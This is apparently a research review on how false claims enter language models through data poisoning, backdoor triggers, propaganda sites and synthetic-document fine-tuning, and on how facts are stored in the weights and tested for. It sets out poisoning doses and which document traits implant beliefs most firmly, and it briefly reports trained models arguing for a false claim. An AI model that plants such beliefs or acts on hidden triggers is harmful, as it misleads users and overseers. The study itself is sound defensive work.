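For opinions with little opposition, the amount of planted text may matter more than its share of the training data, much as it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoors. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so the same share meant more planted tokens. At a share of 0.01%, the smallest model received about 260,000 planted tokens and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. A model with 709 million weights received about 280,000 at a tenth of that share, 0.001%, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. Other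 pairs match less well. About 600,000 tokens shifted a 150-million-weight model's preference by 16 points, while about 520,000 shifted the largest model's by 11.2.

The form of a planted text affects whether it reaches the training set and whether its effect lasts. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted preference claims. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the training set because it was missing from the plain text extracted from the page. Plain prose shifted the base models about as much as text laid out as a chat, but the effect of plain prose on the largest model disappeared after training on conversations.

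### Doses in fine-tuning and continued pretraining

When researchers train an existing model on a false claim, the claim usually makes up a far larger share of the training data. Tian and Rizoiu used 1,000 false statements for each altered capital city, and 100 passages in 256,000 tokens for the bushfire story. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 varied documents for each claim, all consistent with one false account. These amounts worked for many claims, but smaller amounts might have worked too.

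Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. When they taught a Llama model with eight billion weights to obey harmful requests after a trigger, adding more clean examples made little difference. Larger models may need less exposure. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compared 23 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour more quickly. But Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on their planted comparisons.

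The main doses are set out below. The tests differ too much for the effects to be ranked.

| Study | Stage and model | Planted text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining on 100 billion tokens | 0.001% of tokens; 2,000 articles | 4.8% rise in harmful medical content |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining; 604 million to 7 billion weights | 0.1% of tokens | Bias towards false answers survived chat training |
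| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining; 600 million to 13 billion weights | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger; no false claim tested |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining; 65 million to 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Company preference shifted by 3 to 21 points, or 1 to 7 after chat training |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining; Qwen3.5 | 100 passages in 256,000 tokens | Arson arrests asserted in 15 of 36 answers |
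| Slocum and colleagues | Fine-tuning; 70 billion weights | 40,000 documents per claim | Models often used the claim in related tasks |

Fine-tuning on new facts can cause errors even when the facts are true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a Google PaLM 2 model on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions it could not. The model learned the new answers more slowly. As it learned them, it made more errors about facts it already knew, though stopping training early prevented many of these mistakes.

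Slocum and colleagues' models later absorbed new claims from varied documents, so slow learning from question-answer pairs doesn't mean that fine-tuning cannot teach facts. Tian and Rizoiu also found that further training can damage a model whether the facts are true or false. After training on false capitals, a nine-billion-weight Qwen model lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. A copy trained on the true capitals lost only 0.3 points less.

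### Whether models discount unreliable sources

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could learn from training to trust some sources more than others, as a careful reader trusts an encyclopedia more than an anonymous comment. They attached one of two meaningless tags to definitions of invented names. In the first round of training, definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers that accompanied them, while definitions with the other tag did not. The second round added new definitions with the same tags but no questions. The model later made more use of the new definitions whose tag had been reliable in the first round.

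Slocum and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models favour trustworthy-looking sources when training documents conflict. But the tags were much cleaner signals than anything on the web, where a forum post may be more accurate than a polished site. Models can also learn false claims from informal sources, as Tian and Rizoiu's models learned the arson story from Facebook posts. Tian and Rizoiu did not train a model on the same story in newspaper form, so their experiment can't show whether the models gave the posts any less weight.

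The evidence about sources that a model reads in its prompt is more direct. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

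This order reversed when a social media user's table appeared twice. All 13 models then preferred it to the government's table, even though the repetition added no new source. Repeating the table shifted their preference by 30 percentage points on average, almost as much as adding a matching table from a different user (34 points). Naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6 points, so most of the effect came from repeating the text rather than from having a second source.

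Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained a four-billion-weight Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed almost 80% of the repetition effect. All these tests used multiple-choice questions about fictional subjects, so the models had no prior knowledge to help them decide.

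The results also do not transfer directly to training. In a prompt, the model can compare both claims and their sources at once. During training, the claims usually appear in separate documents, so a source label can help only if the model has learned to connect it with the claim. In both settings, repeating a claim makes the model more likely to favour it.

A model may also recognise a poor source and repeat its claims anyway. In *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), models received a document in the style of fan fiction, a forum post or an unsigned rant, along with irrelevant pages and a question that only the unreliable document answered. The instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and abstain if unsure. Every model had an error rate above 35%, and most repeated the unreliable claim nearly every time, although all could identify the better sources when asked directly.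 Models that reasoned before answering did better. The systems tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

### Propaganda networks and live search

Some of the best-known false answers came from live search rather than training. Ahdritz and Kleiman recount that Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, recommended adding glue to pizza and eating rocks. The advice was apparently based on joke posts on Reddit and articles in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

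The same distinction matters in the dispute over the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of the tests, and that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit these sites, and some researchers suspect they exist to feed false claims to language models, a tactic they call *LLM grooming*.

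Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the alarm. They tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of the responses and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They attribute these cases mainly to gaps in reliable coverage, where a search finds the propaganda instead. NewsGuard's results probably differ partly because it built its test around false claims that the network was known to spread.

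Neither result shows that the models learned the claims in training. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page through search, while a false answer without a link could have come from either search or training. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help to tell which. The figure of 3.6 million articles is also a poor measure of how much of this material the models were trained on, since many of the articles are copies or translations of the same material and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many passed their filters.

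## How a claim is stored in the weights and retrieved

After training, a model retains the pages that taught it a false claim only as changes to its weights, and other pages have adjusted the same weights many times. Finding the claim inside the model requires knowing where such changes tend to collect and how the model turns them into words.

### The MLP layer as keys and values

The MLP layers are an obvious place to look, since they contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each of them as a memory made of pairs. Each pair has a *key*, *k*, and a *value*, *v*, and both are vectors. When the vector *x* at some word position enters the layer, the layer computes

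output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

The dot product x · k₁ is large when *x* points in the same direction as k₁, and in the simplest design *f* turns negative numbers into zero. A key therefore detects a pattern in the text, and the layer adds the key's value to the residual stream when the pattern is present. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper that interprets the layer the same way, notes that a layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as there are numbers in the residual stream.

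To see what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched wording, while those in the upper layers more often matched topics.

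The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that came next in the passage that activated the corresponding key most strongly. The match rate was close to zero in the lower layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs in every layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in it. The knuckle claim is therefore unlikely to be stored in one pair that can simply be deleted.

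### A memory that adds its contents together

A simpler model of storage makes the arithmetic easier to follow. An *associative memory* puts all its pairs into one matrix, *W*, by adding them up:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, and vkᵀ is a table that multiplies every number in *v* by every number in *k*. Applying the matrix to the first key gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + …

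If every key has length 1 and the keys are at right angles to each other, the first dot product is 1, the others are 0, and the matrix returns exactly v₁. If the keys overlap, the result also contains some of v₂. Researchers call this *interference* or *cross-talk*.

Suppose that *k* is the key for "cracking your knuckles" and that training has written two values for it, "no harm" at strength 1 and "arthritis" at strength 3. Let the two value vectors also have length 1 and be at right angles. Then

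Wk = 1 × v(no harm) + 3 × v(arthritis)

The true answer gets a score of 1 and "arthritis" gets 3. The model converts scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If these are the only possible answers, "arthritis" gets e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. *W* holds both answers, which differ only in direction and strength, so nothing in it marks "arthritis" as false. Subtracting exactly 3 × v(arthritis)kᵀ from *W* would leave only the true answer, which is an idealised version of what editing methods such as ROME attempt.

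*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a small transformer, taken from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues, whose matrix stores each next word at a strength equal to the logarithm of its probability. Only the gap between strengths affects the softmax, so a strength of 3 against 1 corresponds to e², or about 7.4, false pages for every true one, rather than three. For the 70 false pages and 30 true ones in the earlier example, the gap would be 0.85, and the softmax would return the original 70%. This matrix was built by hand, but it shows how a store of this kind could reproduce the proportions that next-word training rewards.

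Interference can spread a false claim to a similar subject. Suppose the same matrix links "cracking your back" to "relief" at strength 1, and the key for backs has a dot product of 0.4 with the key for knuckles. A question about backs gives "relief" a score of 1, "arthritis" a score of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and "no harm" a score of 0.4. "Arthritis" is the most probable answer, at 44%, even though no training page said it about backs, so a search of the training data would not find a page that states it.

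A memory without overlap would avoid such errors, but it would hold much less. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns can store roughly *d*² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the keys point in random directions. If the keys are all at right angles to each other, the limit is *d*. When *d* is 1,000, random keys allow something approaching a million pairs, compared with a thousand for keys at right angles.

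Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, extended this analysis to MLP layers of the kind that current models use. They showed that such a layer is mathematically equivalent to an associative memory once its keys have gone through a suitable transformation. They then studied the *margin*, the amount by which a stored answer outscores a competitor. For a layer they constructed with random keys and values,

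smallest margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where *F* is the number of facts, *m* the number of key-value pairs in the layer, *d* the width of its vectors and *C* a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the rest is the most that cross-talk from the other facts can take away. More facts mean more cross-talk, and a larger layer means less.

A margin just above zero is enough for recall if the layer receives the exact key. In a transformer, the key comes from attention heads, and other words in the text distort it slightly. When Garcia and colleagues placed such layers inside a one-layer transformer, recall stayed poor until the margin was well above zero. If large models behave similarly, a model might recall a claim stored with a small margin under one wording of a question but not another. Garcia and colleagues did not test this in a pretrained model.

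This theory doesn't depend on whether the stored pairs are true. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) measures storage by the number of weights a layer needs to be able to hold any possible assignment of values to keys. A layer with enough weights can store either Paris or Washington as the capital of France. This definition treats each fact as arbitrary, but true statements may be easier to learn when they follow a rule and false ones don't. Krestnikov's models, for example, learned correct arithmetic solutions more easily than random errors. True claims about a person's birthplace or employer have little of that advantage.

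### Following one sentence through the network

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how trained models retrieve facts, using about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers). One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute.

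The process begins at "Music", the last word of the subject's name, where early MLP layers add information about the company to the residual stream. This happens before the model has used the question to select the relevant part. Geva and colleagues call this *enrichment*. They converted the vector at that position into a ranking of tokens and found that, in the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

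Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the last position, at "by", where the model predicts the next word. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking the last position's attention to the words outside the subject, several layers at a time. The probability of the correct answer fell by 35% to 45%. The drop was largest when they blocked attention in layers before those where the last position draws on the subject.

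Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute, moving "Apple" from the enriched vector at "Music" to the last position. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in these layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did much more than copy the most prominent word.

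Some of those heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. Earlier work with causal tracing, a method for finding which activations restore a correct answer, had suggested that facts are stored mainly in MLP layers in the middle of the network. Based on the 2023 experiments by Geva and colleagues, the early MLP layers and the attention heads may also store part of a claim.

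This sequence does not cover every answer. MLP layers produced the final answer as their top token in 31.3% of GPT-2's prompts, and in about a tenth of those cases no attention layer had done so. Reading intermediate vectors as words is also an approximation, particularly in early layers. Still, the sequence is a plausible explanation for Gottesman and colleagues' observation that models are more often right about facts whose training passages name both entities explicitly. A passage that uses "the company" instead of "Beats Music" gives the model less opportunity to attach the fact to that name.

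### One answer from many contributions

Although recall happens in a sequence of steps, the residual stream adds contributions together, so several partial contributions can produce an answer that none of them would produce alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied prompts such as an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". Some attention heads mostly read the subject and promote things associated with it, even when those are irrelevant to the question. Others read the relation and promote answers of the right kind, without favoring the correct one. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation.

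In an invented example, contributions based on "Beats Music" add 2 to the scores of "Apple" and "headphones", while those based on "is owned by" add 2 to the scores of "Apple" and "Google". Either set alone leaves a tie, but together they give "Apple" a score of 4 and the other two words 2 each, which the softmax turns into a 79% probability for "Apple". A false answer can benefit in the same way. Words like "arthritis" often follow "causes", whatever the subject, so producing "arthritis" may take a smaller contribution from "knuckles" than producing "no harm" would.

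Nichani and colleagues found a related effect in a simplified model with a single attention head. During training, the model learned which answers go with a relation before it learned which answer goes with which subject. In between, it gave each subject an answer typical of the relation. They call this the hallucination stage, and a falsehood the model produces during it is a guess rather than a claim learned from the text. They also proved that a small transformer can store its facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, as long as one of the two is large enough.

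In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the vector for a subject already contains its attributes added together, and that the MLP layer only selects the one needed to answer the question. They trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, froze it, and replaced the subjects' vectors with new ones that encoded entirely new facts. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, because its MLP layer had learned how to select an attribute and the facts themselves were in the vectors.

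When the vectors were too short to hold everything, 78% to 84% of the model's errors were other attributes of the right subject, as if it had named a company's founder when asked for its owner. The rate expected by chance was 0.37%. These false answers were also absent from the training text. If large models make the same kind of mistake, investigators who find a wrong answer that would correctly answer a different question about the same subject should suspect a retrieval error before they search for a false document.

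Ravfogel and colleagues' evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. In five models, they could often read a subject's attribute from the vector at the last token of its name, using a linear calculation. For facts about people, this reading scored 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 is perfect. The layers therefore seem to add much of the information, which fits the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. Both accounts could be right about large models, with early MLP layers building the subject's vector and later ones selecting from it. But if the input vector for a name already contains some of a claim, changing the MLP weights alone may not remove it.

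Removing part of the network does not reliably show what that part contributed. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by McGrath and colleagues on *self-repair*, in which later layers increase their contributions when researchers switch off an earlier one, and partly restore the original output. If someone disables an MLP layer and the model still outputs "arthritis", the layer may have had nothing to do with the claim, or it may have been the main source, with later layers making up the loss. The paper also cites research that traced individual facts to sparse sets of weights spread over several layers.

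### Claims that work in one direction

Models may also store a fact separately for each direction in which people state it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts, each linking a person's name to a description. Models trained with the name first could give the description when prompted with the name, but when given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. The problem also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can usually reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in what training stored.

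The associative memory has the same limitation. The entry vkᵀ returns *v* when the matrix receives *k*, but when the matrix receives *v*, the entry returns v(k · v), which is close to zero if the two vectors are unrelated. Getting *k* back would require another entry, kvᵀ, which training on text in the original order does not write. This explanation fits the experiment, but Berglund and colleagues did not trace the failure to particular weights.

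A model that completes "Cracking your knuckles causes" with "arthritis" may not mention knuckles when someone asks what causes arthritis. Popular misconceptions probably appear in the training data in both orders, so the model may have learned each order separately. Checking or correcting only one could leave the other in place.

### What researchers could not decode

False claims would be easier to find if researchers could read the facts in an MLP layer directly. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to do this for a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They reduced the relevant part of a pretrained model to five MLP layers that take in an athlete's name and produce a vector from which the sport can be read. These layers were 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

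Nanda and colleagues could thus say roughly where the lookup happened, but not how the five layers turned a particular name into a particular sport. They ruled out some simple explanations but judged that they had mostly failed at their more ambitious goal. Their task was also a favourable case, with short names, a few possible answers and an attribute that is easy to check. A claim such as "police arrested more than 180 people for arson" has several parts and no single word as its answer.

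### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Later work at Anthropic found part of the mechanism that controls whether a model answers at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with *attribution graphs*, diagrams that estimate how internal features contribute to an output. A *feature* here is a recurring pattern of activation that researchers can label, such as one that responds to a certain city. To build the graphs, the team replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximation that is easier to interpret.

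Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. Features associated with being unable to answer were active by default. For Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppressed these default features, and the model answered "basketball". For Batkin, the default features stayed active, and the model answered that it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

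The same mechanism may explain some guesses about real people. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised his name and that this suppressed its refusal to answer, even though it could not recall a specific paper he had written.

These features track how familiar a subject is, not whether a claim about it is true. Subjects of popular misconceptions are usually very familiar, so the mechanism would probably let the false answer through. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include a false claim that the model had learned from its training text. The graphs also have large gaps, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

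### Whether false claims take the same route

The simplest hypothesis is that models store and retrieve true and false claims in the same way. The training penalty is the same for both, and the theory of associative memory does not include a separate store for falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues' transformer learned random pairings that were neither true nor false of anything outside the experiment. If the training text had always named Samsung as the owner of Beats Music, a model would presumably enrich "Music" with "Samsung" and extract it at "by", as it now extracts "Apple".

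Researchers have done little to test directly whether models store and retrieve false claims the same way as true ones. Geva and colleagues' 2023 study kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and Nanda and colleagues used the sports that athletes actually play. None of the studies described here traced a false claim from the training text through the network and compared its path with a true claim's.

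The closest comparison is with false statements in the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They identified some attention heads that promote the memorised answer, "Warsaw", and others that promote the one in the prompt. Because the falsehood was in the prompt and the fact was in the weights, the experiment can't show what happens when both are in the weights.

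In practice, the words around a question could still affect retrieval of a learned falsehood more than retrieval of an undisputed fact. This would happen if a model had tied "arthritis" to forum-style text and "no harm" to medical text.

Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on the false claim and a matched control on the true one, then blocking the same layers and positions in both. If blocking reduced recall by similar amounts, that would suggest that true and false claims share a retrieval route when a model has been trained on only one version. Most popular misconceptions would need a further test on models trained on both versions, because the true and false answers then compete at the last position, and blocking a layer could weaken either one.

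## Confirming that the model holds the claim

An investigation often starts when a model states one false claim. The model may have learned the claim in training, or it may have guessed, followed a leading prompt or repeated a page from a search tool. Researchers say that a model *believes* a claim if it states the claim, uses it in other tasks and maintains it when challenged. The word describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness. To check for this behaviour, a tester can ask about the claim directly and in different words, let the model write freely, ask related questions, set tasks that depend on the claim, challenge the answer over several turns, and run the same tests on a matched control.

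### Asking the same thing in different ways

The direct question should be plain, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", and asked in a new conversation with search turned off. The tester should also remove, or at least read, the *system prompt*, the instructions that developers place before a conversation. When a claim comes from the system prompt, a model's answer usually says so, but training can change that. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with eight billion weights on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, a marked part of the system prompt stated the false fact. When they then put a new false fact in that part of the prompt, 86% of the model's answers to simple questions relied on it without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9% before the fine-tuning.

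Repeating the question helps to rule out a guess. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over ten possible answers, the probability that it gives the same one five times in a row is 10 × (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 10,000. For a yes-or-no question it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so open questions are better. The program must sample tokens at random, or the answer will never vary. A steady answer can still be a guess based on the form of the question. If the model also says that tapping your elbows a lot causes arthritis, it has probably learned how such questions are usually answered rather than a claim about knuckles.

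Testers need paraphrases because a model can seem to hold a false claim when asked one way and not when asked another. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on 128 false statements about each of 12 capitals. When they asked for the city, the model gave the false one in 6 of 12 cases, but when they asked for a factual sentence, it did so in 11. A smaller Qwen model gave 11 false cities in short answers but 12 true descriptions in sentences.

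The tester should also let the model write its own answer, because the true capital had the higher score in 10 of the 17 cases where the Llama model wrote a false capital. This matters even more for a claim with no one-word answer. For example, the tester can ask for a short briefing on the bushfires and see whether the model mentions arson without any cue.

### Related questions

A model can give the same answer every time and still be easily persuaded to change it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context to the prompt, such as other chatbots agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched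 to Jacob Palis when the simulated chatbots gave his name.

Xu and colleagues proposed a score that also counts how well the model answers questions about related facts:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here *p* is the share of repeated answers that are correct for the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for *m* related questions. The second part is a geometric mean, which one low share can pull down sharply. If a model always answers the main question correctly and its shares for four related questions are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.52, although the ordinary average of the four shares is 0.7. Among questions that the Qwen model had always answered correctly, pressure from peers cut accuracy by 17.6 points for the 35% with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest.

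These facts were all true. To score a false claim, a tester would count the answers that agree with it, using related questions whose answers depend on whether the claim is true. For the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, the tester could ask "Would a pianist lower her risk of arthritis by no longer cracking her knuckles?" but not "How many joints does a finger have?" Nobody has yet shown that the score predicts how firmly a model keeps to a false claim.

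### Tasks that depend on the claim

A model that recites a claim may still ignore it when writing code or planning a budget. To study this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights. The claims had four degrees of plausibility. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The fourth contained egregiously false claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

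The team compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was prompting. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace a stored fact. The third was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which the model trains on many machine-written articles, papers and textbook passages that all treat the claim as true. They mixed the 40,000 documents for each claim with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without these the model kept mentioning the claim in unrelated answers.

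One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe temperature safety in a commercial bakery, and to make a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Another language model classified each answer as fitting the false or the true account but skipped ambiguous answers, so the results exclude them.

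Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the claims in such tasks, although it used the egregious ones much less often. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It is designed to replace one short item with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome", but these claims came with several paragraphs of supporting detail, which the team had to split into single sentences. Adding more rewritten versions of each sentence did not help. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well AlphaEdit would replace a simple fact.

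In another test, the team kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on the related tasks. Two models can therefore give the same false answer to a direct question even if only one of them applies the claim in related tasks.

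In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues test which documents strengthen a model's false belief most, by having Claude revise poor drafts in different ways. Belief grew substantially stronger when the documents were more consistent with the false account and stated it more clearly. Making them look more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether they attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. A warning at the start of every document that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief hardly mattered, except for the egregious claims. A false claim may therefore come from pages that don't look reputable, and a label such as "satire" may not have prevented the model from learning it.

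### Challenging the answer

Prompted and document-trained models performed similarly on the related tasks but differed when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often dropped it, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude.

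In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. A model trained on documents saying that the amendment had passed still reported that it won 52% to 48% when told to distrust its training. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit both gave the true result.

Egregious claims were much less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. How plausible the model found a claim before training predicted fairly well how well the training worked. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false option explained about 60% of the variation between claims.

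More reasoning also had little effect. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model implanted with six claims changed its position in at most 10% of cases, even with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. That limit is short by current standards, so longer reasoning might still lead the model to reject some claims.

Showing a model the correct account is a poor test of what it learned. When a simulated search tool returned the correct account, the document-trained models often accepted it, but the original model accepted the false account from the same tool about as readily. The experiment therefore mostly measured how much models trust search results.

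A simpler challenge is to rebut the model twice. Sutradhar and Roger first asked whether the model was sure, saying that reliable sources disagreed, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Their prompt-conditioned model kept to its claims less often than models trained on documents about the particular claim. A model may retract just to please the user, so the tester should try the same two rebuttals on a true claim that is about as familiar to the model. If the model retracts that too, its retraction of the false claim is only weak evidence that it didn't hold the claim.

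### What the activations can add

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief in the models' activations. They used 200 general-knowledge questions to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from activations whether a statement is true. They applied it to pairs of statements, one giving the implanted answer and the other the true one. The implanted claim passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. Claims implanted through prompting or synthetic documents usually passed, except for the most egregious ones.

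This test is too lenient to confirm that a model has learned a claim. Claims given in the prompt passed it even though the models often abandoned them when challenged, so the probe may partly reflect what was just stated in the prompt.

The second experiment looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and included 20 other facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the falsehoods about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

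A successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement appeared. Sutradhar and Roger instead translated activations into words, and found few words such as "false" or "wrong" while their model was using a false fact from its prompt. This is consistent with the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence of belief.

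### From an answer to a decision

A model's direct answer also poorly predicts how often it will act on a claim. Tian and Rizoiu measured the difference with a game called *Guess the Capital*. They trained models on 1,000 false statements about each chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matched controls on true statements in the same positions. Neither training set mentioned the game.

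Each game has eight city cards, one for the true capital, one for the false capital and six for other cities. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the card that agrees with the most answers. The questions are arranged so that any two cards call for different answers to exactly four of them. If the model gives Berlin's answer to three of the four questions that separate Berlin from Paris, and answers the other three questions correctly, the rule picks Berlin because that card agrees with six answers and Paris agrees with only four. One Berlin answer is not enough, and two produce a tie.

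The gap can be large. After false training, the eight-billion-weight Llama model preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct tests, but its answers led to the false card in only 2.8% of games. The control's answers did so in 1.1% of games, so the false statements added 1.7 percentage points. All eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests, and the increase over the control in the game ranged from 1.7 to 14.4 points.

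The game tolerates a single wrong answer, which explains only part of the gap. In the smallest Qwen model, individual answers that distinguished between the two capitals favoured the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% in the controls. The direct test also has the model complete sentences that resemble its training text, which probably makes the claim look more widely used than it is.

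Counting only choices of the false capital underestimates the damage. The Llama model chose the true capital in 88.4% of games, compared with 95.8% for its control, and most of the lost games went to unrelated cities. This can happen when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the combination can match a third city's card better than either of theirs. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points.

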